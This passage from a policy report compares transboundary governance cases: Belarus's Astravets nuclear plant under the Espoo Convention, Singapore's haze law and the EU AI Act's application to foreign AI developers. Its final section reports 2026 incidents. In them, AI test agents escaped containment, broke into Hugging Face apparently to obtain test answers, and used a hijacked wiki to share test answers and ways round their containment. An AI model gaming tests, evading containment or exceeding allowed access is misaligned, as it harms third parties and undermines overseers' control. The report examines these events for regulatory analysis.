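Lithuania was the affected state in the third dispute. Belarus chose Astravets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius, as the site for its first nuclear plant. The Russian state company Rosatom built the two reactors and Russia lent $10 billion for them, according to RFE/RL's *Belarus Launches Nuclear Power Plant Despite 'Safety Issues'* (2020). Lithuania opposed any plant on that site and complained to the Implementation Committee in June 2011. According to The Baltic Course, Lithuanian authorities objected that the impact study did not analyse other sites and that its Lithuanian translation was poor.

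| Year | Under the Espoo Convention | At the plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Lithuania complains | |
| 2013 | Committee finds a breach | Construction begins |
| 2014 | Parties confirm the breach | |
| 2017 | Parties, meeting in Minsk, postpone a further decision | |
| 2019 | Parties find the choice of site insufficiently justified | |
| 2020 | Parties reaffirm the breach in December | First reactor starts in November |
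| 2023 | Parties note insufficient progress | Second reactor starts |
| 2025 | | Belarus decides to add a third reactor |

The committee's main finding in 2013 was that Belarus had chosen the site before informing Lithuania, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Espoo Convention’s Implementation Committee Finds That Belarus Breached the International Convention*. In 2014 the parties asked Belarus to seek an independent assessment of the site from the International Atomic Energy Agency (Mitev, 2014, *Belarus nuclear plant in non compliance with Espoo Convention*). The 2019 decision concerned the impact study, which mentioned other locations but gave too little information to justify choosing Astravets.

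Lithuania passed a law that would ban electricity imports from Belarus once the Astravets nuclear plant was running. On 3 November 2020, Lithuania's grid operator detected output from the plant at 11:06 and cut the capacity for electricity trade with Belarus to zero at 11:38, according to Pakėnienė (2020), *Lithuania blocks electricity trade with Belarus as Astravyets nuclear plant goes online*.

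The ban had gaps. The Polish research institute OSW (2020) pointed out that the Baltic states still shared a power grid with Belarus and Russia, so electricity could flow across the border without anyone trading it. Lithuanian politicians also suspected that Belarusian power was entering the Baltic market through Latvia's connection with Russia, according to LRT's *Belarus' nuclear plant, Moscow, and political infighting*. The Baltic states left the shared grid only in February 2025, after both reactors had entered service.

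Belarus has not conceded since. In March 2026 Lithuania told other EU governments that questions its nuclear regulator had sent the previous May were still unanswered. Its note, the Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026), called for Belarus to suspend both the plant and its expansion. In late October, Belarus's energy minister said a general agreement with Rosatom on the third reactor was almost ready, according to SB News' *Energy Ministry*.

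Belarus does follow parts of the procedure. At the end of 2025 it notified Lithuania of a planned radioactive waste store and named three possible sites. Lithuania sent 27 comments. But in its note, Lithuania mentions media reports that Belarus had already begun work at the site closest to Vilnius.

### Why Lithuania closed its reactors and Belarus kept building

Lithuania wanted EU membership for the trade, investment and political protection from Russia it brought, and refusing to close Ignalina would have put these benefits at risk. The aid then covered part of the cost of closure. Since Lithuania had inherited its reactors from the Soviet Union, the aid did not reward it for creating a danger.

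Belarus was not trying to join the EU, and its loan from Russia alone was several times what the EU will have spent on Ignalina by 2027. A finding of non-compliance did not deprive Belarus of anything or forbid the plant. Belarus could have compared the sites properly, consulted Lithuania fully and still chosen Astravets.

The trade ban cost Belarus little compared with the value of the plant, because Belarus could use the electricity at home in place of gas. The ban also took effect only after Belarus had spent most of the money. A threat to close the market is most useful before construction, when the home state can still avoid the cost of building by giving way. Lithuania would have needed Latvia and Estonia to join it at that stage, but the three were still arguing in 2020 about how to treat electricity from the east. Better safeguards would probably not have restored the trade, because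 Lithuania objected to the site itself.

The prospect of EU membership seems to give less leverage when the members disagree, as they did over Temelín. Austria could delay the Czech application, but several other members had reactors and did not want a neighbour's objections to become enforceable in court. On Ignalina, the EU acted together and put its demand into binding law. The demands also concerned different kinds of plant. Ignalina's reactors were old and of a notorious design, whereas Temelín and Astravets were new plants whose owners expected decades of income from them. Three cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in outcomes came from the leverage and how much from the reactors.

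### Fear, other motives and joint reviews

A neighbouring country's alarm may exceed the real risk. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open the only nuclear power station their country had built, and Austria has opposed nuclear energy ever since. A government that opposes all nuclear power is unlikely to be satisfied by safety improvements to a reactor. Domestic politics also played a part. In January 2002 a party in Austria's governing coalition organised a petition to veto Czech membership of the EU unless the Temelín plant closed, and more than 900,000 Austrians signed it.

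Belarus made a similar complaint about Lithuania before the 2019 vote, as BelTA's *Belarus urges to prevent political manipulation of Espoo Convention instruments* reports. Lithuania had reasons besides safety to oppose the plant, since it wanted to reduce Russian influence over its energy supply. When it complained in 2011, it was also planning its own nuclear plant beside a lake it shares with Belarus, a plan Lithuanian voters rejected in 2012. Lithuania's other motives don't change the finding that Belarus notified it too late, and its safety concerns may still be valid.

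The Melk agreement was meant to separate the technical questions from the politics. Austrian experts listed 29 concerns, Czech experts answered them, and European Commission officials looked for common ground. The Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) records that the review closed nine of the concerns, passed ten to regular talks between the two countries, and left ten major ones for further review. The officials' task was to help the two sides exchange information, and they did not judge whether the plant was safe.

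In the dispute over the valves, Austria feared that one might stick open in an accident and lead to a large release of radiation. The Czech regulator considered one type of valve proven because similar valves had passed tests, but the companies kept the detailed test data secret. The review clarified the disagreement but did not resolve it. The EU's nuclear experts also wanted better evidence on the valves, so at least this Austrian concern reflected more than a general dislike of nuclear power.

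Talks between the two countries continued for years. By 2008 a joint parliamentary commission had resolved the questions about the consequences of severe accidents, but only part of the dispute over earthquake risk. The Government of the Czech Republic's *Parliamentary Commission “Temelín“ Declares Its Mission Completed* (2008) adds that both sides accepted that each country may choose its own energy policy and that its neighbours have a legitimate interest in nuclear safety. The joint review narrowed the dispute but did not change either government's overall position.

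### Consultation before a training run or a release

The Espoo Convention, as written, would not cover AI. Its list of activities does not include AI models, and it deals with effects on the environment, including human health, that have a physical origin in another country. It also excludes impacts that are "exclusively of a global nature". The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and China is not a party. Governments could adapt its sequence of notice, study, consultation and decision for AI, but they would have to add several provisions that a power station does not need.

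The convention applies only to projects that need a decision from a public authority under national law. A reactor needs a licence, so the government can consult its neighbours while it can still refuse the project. To consult other countries about an AI model in the same way, the home state would need a similar decision to make. If a developer can train or release a model without permission, a foreign government may comment, but no official can act on its comments.

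Someone would also have to disclose that the project exists. Lithuania could watch the plant at Astravets being built over several years. Outsiders may be able to see a data centre, but they cannot tell from the outside whether it is training a new model or serving existing customers. Developers would have to report large training runs to their home government, which would then notify the other government, and both governments would need a way to check that the reports were complete. The requirement could apply to runs above a computing threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ operations. That would miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities, and might miss later changes that make a model more capable without a new training run.

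Timing is also harder. Engineers can assess a reactor from its design before construction, but a developer does not know exactly what a model can do until after training. A single consultation would therefore come either too early to reveal much or too late to affect the training. A workable arrangement might have two stages. Before training, the developer would describe its security, its planned tests and the results that would make it stop. Before release, it would share the test results. The first stage is needed because some of the danger arises before release, as the testing incidents of July 2026 showed. To keep pace with developers, the consultation would also have to take weeks rather than the years it takes for a power station.

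The affected states would need sensitive information, but the convention, like the 2001 draft articles, lets governments withhold commercial and security secrets. Austria did not get the details of some valve tests at Temelín because they were kept secret. The problem is worse with AI, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack might help an attacker. A small group of cleared experts could examine the model on the developer's premises and report only their conclusions. Their governments would have to trust those conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

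A home government could not hold separate talks with every country that a model might affect, so those countries would need to choose representatives or rely on a shared technical body. Consultation on an open-weight model also has to finish before release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards, whereas a reactor that turns out to be dangerous can still close, as both reactors at Ignalina did.

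## Singapore's law against foreign companies that cause haze

Singapore has tried to act directly against companies, whereas Lithuania's dispute over Astravets was with a government. A 2014 law lets Singapore fine a company for smoke that drifts over from a plantation in Indonesia, even if the company has no connection with Singapore.

### The smoke and the 2002 agreement

Plantation companies and farmers in Indonesia use fire to clear land cheaply for oil palm and pulpwood. Much of the land is drained peat, which burns easily and is hard to put out. In dry years, the smoke can cover Singapore and Malaysia for weeks.

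Singapore rates its air on the Pollutant Standards Index (PSI), where readings above 100 are unhealthy and readings above 300 are hazardous. In June 2013 the index peaked at 401. The 24-hour reading reached 246, above the previous record of 138, set in 1997, according to REACH's *Public Consultation on Transboundary Haze Pollution Bill*. In 2015 readings passed 300 again, and the government closed primary and secondary schools.

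The economists Euston Quah and Eugene Or estimate that the latest severe haze, in September and October 2026, cost Singapore S$2.32 billion (about US$1.8 billion), including the costs of illness, early deaths and lost tourism. Pravda.ru's *2026 haze imposes S$2.32 billion cost on Singapore despite lower pollution intensity* (2026) reports that this is 4% above their adjusted figure for 2015. People in Sumatra and Kalimantan, who live near the fires, breathe far more of the smoke, so Indonesia has strong reasons of its own to stop the burning. Indonesia also had laws against burning. When it introduced the 2014 bill, Singapore's Ministry of the Environment and Water Resources (2014) blamed the fires on weak enforcement of those laws.

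Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had signed an agreement on haze in 2002. RSIS (2015), a Singaporean school of international studies, explained that the agreement requires members to take measures against haze, and requires a country where the smoke starts to respond promptly when a neighbour asks for information. But Indonesia ratified it only in September 2014, after every other member.

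Ratification added no penalties. In November 2026 a Malaysian deputy minister acknowledged that the agreement has no mechanism for enforcement between countries or for compensation, according to Malaysiakini's *'Diplomacy alone won't solve haze'*. The agreement's coordinating centre was still not fully running in February 2026, when Fu (2026) expressed support for Indonesia's efforts to get it working, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Transboundary Haze*.

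### How the law ties a company to a fire

Singapore's *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act, 2014* makes it an offence for a company to cause or contribute to haze in Singapore through conduct anywhere in the world. A company also commits an offence if it condones someone else's burning, which includes failing to prevent burning it could have foreseen. A parent company that takes part in managing the landholder can be guilty too. The government justifies applying the law to conduct abroad on the ground that the harm occurs in Singapore, which it calls the *objective territorial principle*.

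In its original form, the law applied once the PSI had stayed at 101 or higher for 24 hours. A court could then fine a company up to S$100,000 for each day of haze, and up to S$50,000 more for each day it ignored an order to fight the fire, to a maximum of S$2 million. Anyone in Singapore who suffers illness, property damage or lost profits can also sue, and those claims are not capped.

The main difficulty is proof, because hundreds of fires may be burning at once. The minister told parliament that any evidence linking a company to the haze would be "circumstantial at best". The Act therefore uses *presumptions*, which are conclusions that a court must accept unless the company disproves them. Suppose a fire breaks out on a plantation in South Sumatra during a spell of haze in Singapore:

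1. Prosecutors show from satellite images and wind data that the smoke is moving towards Singapore. The court presumes that it forms part of the haze, even if other fires are burning nearby.
2. A map from the Indonesian government, or another source the Act recognises, shows the land as belonging to Company A. The court presumes that A owns or occupies it.
3. The court then presumes that A caused the fire or condoned it.
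4. If prosecutors prove that Company B takes part in managing A, the court presumes that B is responsible as well.

At Trail, scientists spent years working out how the gas travelled and what it damaged. Singapore's prosecutors need only show that a company's fire contributed to the haze, not how much. The law's presumptions help private claimants less, since each must still show that the haze caused their own illness or loss.

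A company can defend itself by proving that someone else lit the fire without its knowledge or consent, but it cannot blame its employees or contractors. Reuters' *Singapore approves bill to fine domestic, overseas air polluters* reported that palm oil companies warned in 2014 that poor land records could lead to wrongful prosecutions. The worry is fair for the second step, where an out-of-date map could point to the wrong company. The third step is easier to defend, because a plantation company is better placed than Singapore to find out who started a fire on its land. No court has yet applied either step.

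### The 2015 notices and Indonesia's reaction

Singapore first used the Act on 25 September 2015. The National Environment Agency told four Indonesian companies to put out fires on their land, stop any burning and submit a plan. It also demanded that the Singapore office of Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), one of Indonesia's largest paper companies, provide information about APP's subsidiaries and its suppliers' firefighting. Two more Indonesian companies soon received notices.

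APP supplied information within weeks, according to Wild Singapore News' *NEA sends notice to 6th Indonesian firm over haze* (2015). RSIS's *Singapore Taking Action against Firms Behind Forest Fires* (2016) reports that only two of the six Indonesian companies had replied by April 2016. The Act made the others hard to pursue because officials had to deliver a formal demand for information by hand, and if a company had no office in Singapore, they had to wait until one of its officers visited.

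In May 2016 the agency obtained a court warrant against a director of an Indonesian company. Indonesia's environment minister responded by reviewing all her ministry's cooperation with Singapore and said some of it would end, according to Eco-Business' *Indonesia does a U-turn on haze collaboration with Singapore*. The Jakarta Post's *Singapore targeting private firms linked to Indonesian fires* (2016) reports that she argued the ASEAN agreement did not allow Singapore to enter Indonesia's "legal domain".

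Singapore answered that the Act targets companies whatever their nationality. It said it respected Indonesian sovereignty and had therefore kept asking Indonesia for information about the companies. Singapore said in its *Reply by the Ministry of the Environment and Water Resources to media* (2016) that it had received none. By then Indonesia was a party to the ASEAN agreement and had a duty to respond.

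Singapore closed two of the six cases based on what the companies told it, according to *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on NEA's Investigation on Transboundary Haze in 2015* (Fu, 2021). The other four were still open in October 2026. The Act has not led to any convictions or fines in the more than twelve years since parliament passed it.

### Supermarkets and a green label

The notices did more commercial than legal damage. After the agency named APP, the Singapore Environment Council, which runs the country's green label for consumer products, suspended the label on APP's goods. The Straits Times' *Consumers can put pressure on haze-linked firms by buying green-labelled products* reports that supermarket chains including FairPrice and Sheng Siong then took the goods, including Paseo tissues, off their shelves. Neither the council nor the supermarkets needed proof in court to do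 this.

To regain the label, APP had to meet a stricter standard launched in 2017. The old standard covered only sustainable sourcing and manufacturing, but the new one also required paper companies to manage their peatland, detect fires early and pledge that nobody would burn land on their plantations, according to The Business Times' *Asia Pulp & Paper, tied to haze-linked suppliers, given temporary restrictions* (2026). APP qualified and its products returned. The company says it has invested US$300 million in fire management since 2015.

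Land held by APP's suppliers still burned. The Straits Times' *Behind the blazes* found that three of the ten Indonesian companies that received notices in October 2026 had also received them in 2015, and that all three supply APP. The environmental group Greenpeace counted 928 sources of haze on the land of one of the three, Bumi Mekar Hijau, between 8 August and 18 October. APP replied that a fire on a plantation does not show that the company holding the land started it, because fires can spread from outside. The council put APP's label under temporary restrictions and required daily reports on its response to the fires.

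Shoppers in Singapore have limited power over a company that sells in more than 150 countries. The label probably mattered more as a condition supermarkets could check than as a guide for shoppers. A retailer can ask which plantations supplied a product and check their locations against public satellite data on fires, but few shoppers would do this.

### The tougher law of 2026

Air quality became unhealthy on 4 September 2026, and the haze met the Act's 24-hour threshold the next day. The agency sent its first notices to Indonesian companies six weeks later, on 16 October. On 23 October it also demanded information from ten companies based in Singapore. All ten had acknowledged the notices by 26 October and most said they would cooperate, according to CNA's *What to know about the 10 Singapore-based companies issued notices over transboundary haze*. Acknowledging a notice does not give the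 agency evidence, but most companies did not respond at all in 2015, which suggests that companies with an office in Singapore are much more likely to respond.

On 4 November parliament introduced, debated and passed a set of amendments in one day. Head Topics' *Singapore Passes Law Imposing Fines Up to $20 Million for Transboundary Haze* (2026) gives the main changes:

| | Original Act | Amended Act |
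| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum fine | S$100,000 a day, S$2 million in total | S$1 million a day, S$20 million in total |
| When it applies | After 24 hours of unhealthy air | When a fire abroad creates a risk of haze |
| Reaching foreign companies | Demands for information delivered by hand | Documents sent by email or published online |
| Tracing company links | Relies mainly on companies' own answers | Companies must pay for an outside assessor, who reports to the agency |
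| Defence that someone else lit the fire | Company did not know or consent | Company must also have taken reasonable precautions |
| Cutting off business | No such power | Minister can bar others from trading with a company or lending to it |

The old maximum fine of S$2 million was small compared with APP's profits. The company's operating profit in 2025 was US$1.65 billion, or about S$2 million every eight hours. Even S$20 million is less than four days' profit. Berita Harian's *Pengamat* (2026) reports that courts can now also strip a company of what it gained or saved by burning. This makes the penalty depend less on a fixed cap.

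The power to cut off a company's business could hurt it much more than a fine. In The Straits Times' *Singapore’s stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies ‘corporate pariahs’*, Simon Tay of the Singapore Institute of International Affairs calls this power more significant than any fine. The minister can use it against a company that is only under suspicion, so an innocent company could lose its banks and customers before any trial. Heavy use might also persuade companies to move their offices and share listings elsewhere, which would leave Singapore with less leverage.

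### Law, boycotts, Indonesian policy or rain

Weather explains much of the change from year to year. The severe haze of 1997, 2015 and 2026 came during El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to Indonesia, as The Straits Times' *Unhealthy air quality in S'pore sufficient to trigger haze pollution law* notes. Singapore had a couple of haze-free years before September 2026, but wetter weather could explain them even if the law had no effect. Rain doesn't explain everything, however, since the haze of 2013 came in a year without El Niño.

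Comparing one El Niño year with another is fairer. According to Quah and Or, Singapore had fewer hazy days and a lower average PSI in 2026 than in 2015, even though forecasters had warned of an exceptionally strong El Niño. Better fire prevention may explain the difference, but it may equally be due to winds that carried less of the smoke to Singapore. Global Times' *Indonesia, Singapore agree to form task force to tackle haze-linked wildfire firms* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 1.9 million hectares burned in Indonesia in the nine months to September, about 25 times the area of Singapore.

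If prevention did improve, Indonesian policy is a more likely cause than Singapore's law because it reached far more companies. Mongabay's *Singapore takes legal action against 5 Indonesian companies over haze* (2015) reports that Indonesia was investigating more than 100 companies over the fires. Singapore had sent notices to a handful at that point. In 2019 Indonesia sealed off land belonging to more than 50 companies after fires there. Singapore had taken no action under its Act by late September that year, according to AsiaOne's *Three companies with offices in Singapore fingered for involvement in haze*.

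The three companies that received notices in both years are the best evidence of the law's own effect, and it does not seem to have deterred them. The evidence that the boycott had an effect is stronger, because APP accepted new fire rules to get its label back. But APP was also under official investigation at the time, and Singapore's notice helped to set off the boycott. To separate the effects of the investigation and the boycott, researchers would need to compare fires on APP suppliers' land with fires on similar plantations that faced neither, in years with similar rainfall.

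### What such a law needs

A law like this works only if the company has something to lose in the country that passed it. Singapore can put pressure on parent companies and lenders because it is a banking centre and several palm oil and forestry groups list their shares there. A plantation company with no assets or business in Singapore can still ignore the law. Frontier AI developers are often easier to reach because they sell directly to customers abroad, and the EU AI Act depends on this. But a developer that only publishes an open-weight model may have no local sales to lose.

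The affected country also needs evidence that it can collect from outside. Malaysia considered a similar law but dropped it in 2023 because it could not easily get the information it needed for prosecutions, according to *Malaysia drops plans for proposed transborder haze pollution bill*. Singapore's presumptions only reduce this problem, since prosecutors must still prove where the fire was and connect the land to a company. Satellites and maps make that possible for fires, but they cannot show how a developer trained or tested an AI model. Outsiders can, however, test a model once it is on sale.

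A presumption for AI could start from a fact that investigators can prove, such as that an attacker used a particular model. The court would then presume that weak safeguards contributed to the attack, unless the developer showed from its own records that it had taken reasonable precautions. This would resemble Singapore's amended defence, under which a company cannot escape liability just by blaming someone else. The presumption would work best for models that run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can keep records of use. If the attacker ran a private copy of an open-weight model, investigators might never learn which model it was, and the developer would have no records of its use.

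Singapore's law is easier to enforce when a company's home state cooperates. On 27 October 2026, Indonesia and Singapore agreed to set up a joint task force to share evidence and financial intelligence about companies linked to the fires and, if possible, to recover assets, as The Straits Times' *Singapore, Indonesia to set up joint task force to hold firms accountable for forest fires* reports. Arrmanatha Nasir, who announced it as Indonesia's foreign minister, had protested against Singapore's warrant in 2016 as the foreign ministry's spokesman. Each government will still act only within its own jurisdiction, and as of 28 October they had not decided who would staff the task force.

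Even full cooperation on prosecutions would leave the drained peat prone to fire. Quah and Or suggest that affected countries help pay for prevention in Indonesia, in stages and according to results, while the companies responsible remain liable. Paying by results would limit the risk of rewarding companies or officials who let the fires continue.

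## The European Union applies its AI Act to American developers

The European Union has more leverage over foreign AI companies than Singapore, which could threaten them with little more than fines and the loss of a small market. Most large AI developers want to sell in all 27 EU countries. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. In the summer of 2026, just as the EU was gaining the power to enforce those duties, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. But the Act regulates products, and some of the models involved had never been on sale.

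### How the Act reaches a company abroad

The Act applies to any provider that *places a model on the market* in the EU, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The EU's claim to jurisdiction is mainly territorial, because it regulates what companies supply within the EU. Singapore's haze law, by contrast, depends on the effects of conduct abroad.

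The strictest duties cover models with *systemic risk*, those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

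A code of practice explains the Act's requirements in more detail. Independent experts wrote it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Meta refused to sign, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

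The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
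| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report describes the harm, the victims, the model and the events that led to the incident. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

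These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

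ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* calculates that 3% of OpenAI's 2025 turnover is slightly less than €400 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent roughly that much on computing and infrastructure every four days in the third quarter of 2026. A company that sees a large advantage in moving faster might accept such a fine, but losing its European customers would be harder to accept.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it can do no more than impose fines. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act's wording supports either reading, since it lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal and fine a provider that refuses.

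### Hugging Face, Anthropic's tests and a German wiki

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had stopped an intrusion by an AI agent. The agent had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, but Hugging Face did not know whose it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking ability, with some safety filters switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it probably held the test answers. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement.

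On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The models were meant to work in a simulation. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the three cases to a configuration error at Irregular, a company running tests for Anthropic. The error left the models connected to the internet, so unlike OpenAI's models, they did not have to break out first.

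Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, which would meet the code's deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

On 4 September outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports that the agents used it to exchange test answers and ways of getting round their containment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that they wrote about 18,000 posts in two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known about it for weeks. The Commission had received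 an incident report by 8 September, but its spokesman would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

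A duty to report incidents does little good if the developer does not notice them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO reported that the Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but had learned of some cases from the press.

### What the Commission asked

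The Commission has so far relied on its power to demand information:

| Date in 2026 | Recipients | What the Commission wanted to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late August | Developers of some of the most advanced models | How they secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release |
| Late August | More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data | What data they used and how they comply with copyright law |
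| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Details of the summer's incidents and whether they affected organisations in the EU |
| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | How many incidents happened, which affected the EU and what the companies had changed since |

Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the August requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By October the AI Office had also reviewed documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied voluntarily. It judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

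In November the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies had replied by 24 November. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

In early December the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced any proceedings, breach findings or fines over the incidents.

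### Whether the Act covers a model that nobody has released

The case against the Commission rests on the Act's text, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the definitions have the same effect. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it never released.

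In September the Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. It also told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's preamble gives some support to the point about internal use. It states that the duties should not apply to a model used purely internally, as long as the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A company would find it hard to call its use purely internal if its model broke into someone else's systems.

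In October, an unnamed Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the official as saying that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

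The Act applies only when someone supplies a model to the market, and a break-in does not do that, which weakens this argument. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, had taken the opposite view in September, when he told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an agent operates in the real world. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which supports his view. But the drafters had planned trials in mind, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

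The proceedings now being prepared may have a stronger legal basis. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from developing a model with systemic risk, as well as from selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell such models in Europe, so the Commission would not have to show that an escape amounts to a sale. It would still have to connect the escaped model to one on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines would help because they treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. A research model from a separate run would be harder to connect.

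Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle its interpretation soon. He told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty", and that the EU would have to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be broad. The companies could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which would have the final say.

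American states have only partly solved this problem. Huxiu notes that an Illinois law covers model development and that California counts later training towards its computing threshold, but that the main disclosure duties in both states still begin when a company deploys a model.

### What makes an incident serious

According to DLA Piper (2025), an AI incident is *serious* under the Act if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not on this list, so under the Act alone it counts as serious only if it leads to one of these harms. Companies that signed the code agreed to report cybersecurity breaches within five days, even those that cause none of these harms.

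The wiki takeover shows that this definition can miss important incidents. The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so The Next Web could not identify a deadline that clearly applied. Yet for two months OpenAI's agents had been telling one another how to get round their containment, which matters at least as much as stolen credentials to a regulator worried about loss of control.

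Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require a report of the next one. They attribute the difference to luck, because the duty depends on what the agents happen to damage and whether their model counts as being on the market. If OpenAI's agents had escaped in the same way but the first company they attacked had kept them out, the containment failure would have been just as bad. But OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, because the model was unreleased and no serious harm had occurred.

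The EU could close this gap by requiring companies to report near misses. The code currently asks for data on near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident. A broader duty would warn the AI Office earlier but give it far more reports to read, and companies might resist if they expected each report to lead to a penalty. Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses for fear of punishment or an unwarranted shutdown, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. For now, companies still decide how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

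### American pressure and a small office

The US government opposes much of this regulation. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and his administration reacted sharply when the EU fined Google in July 2026. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. According to ZDFheute, an EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement.

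The United States can also cut off the EU's access to the models. In the spring of 2026 the Commission wanted its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic turned down a meeting with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman then said the powers taking effect in August would secure access to Mythos if necessary. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed by 1 June to give ENISA access.

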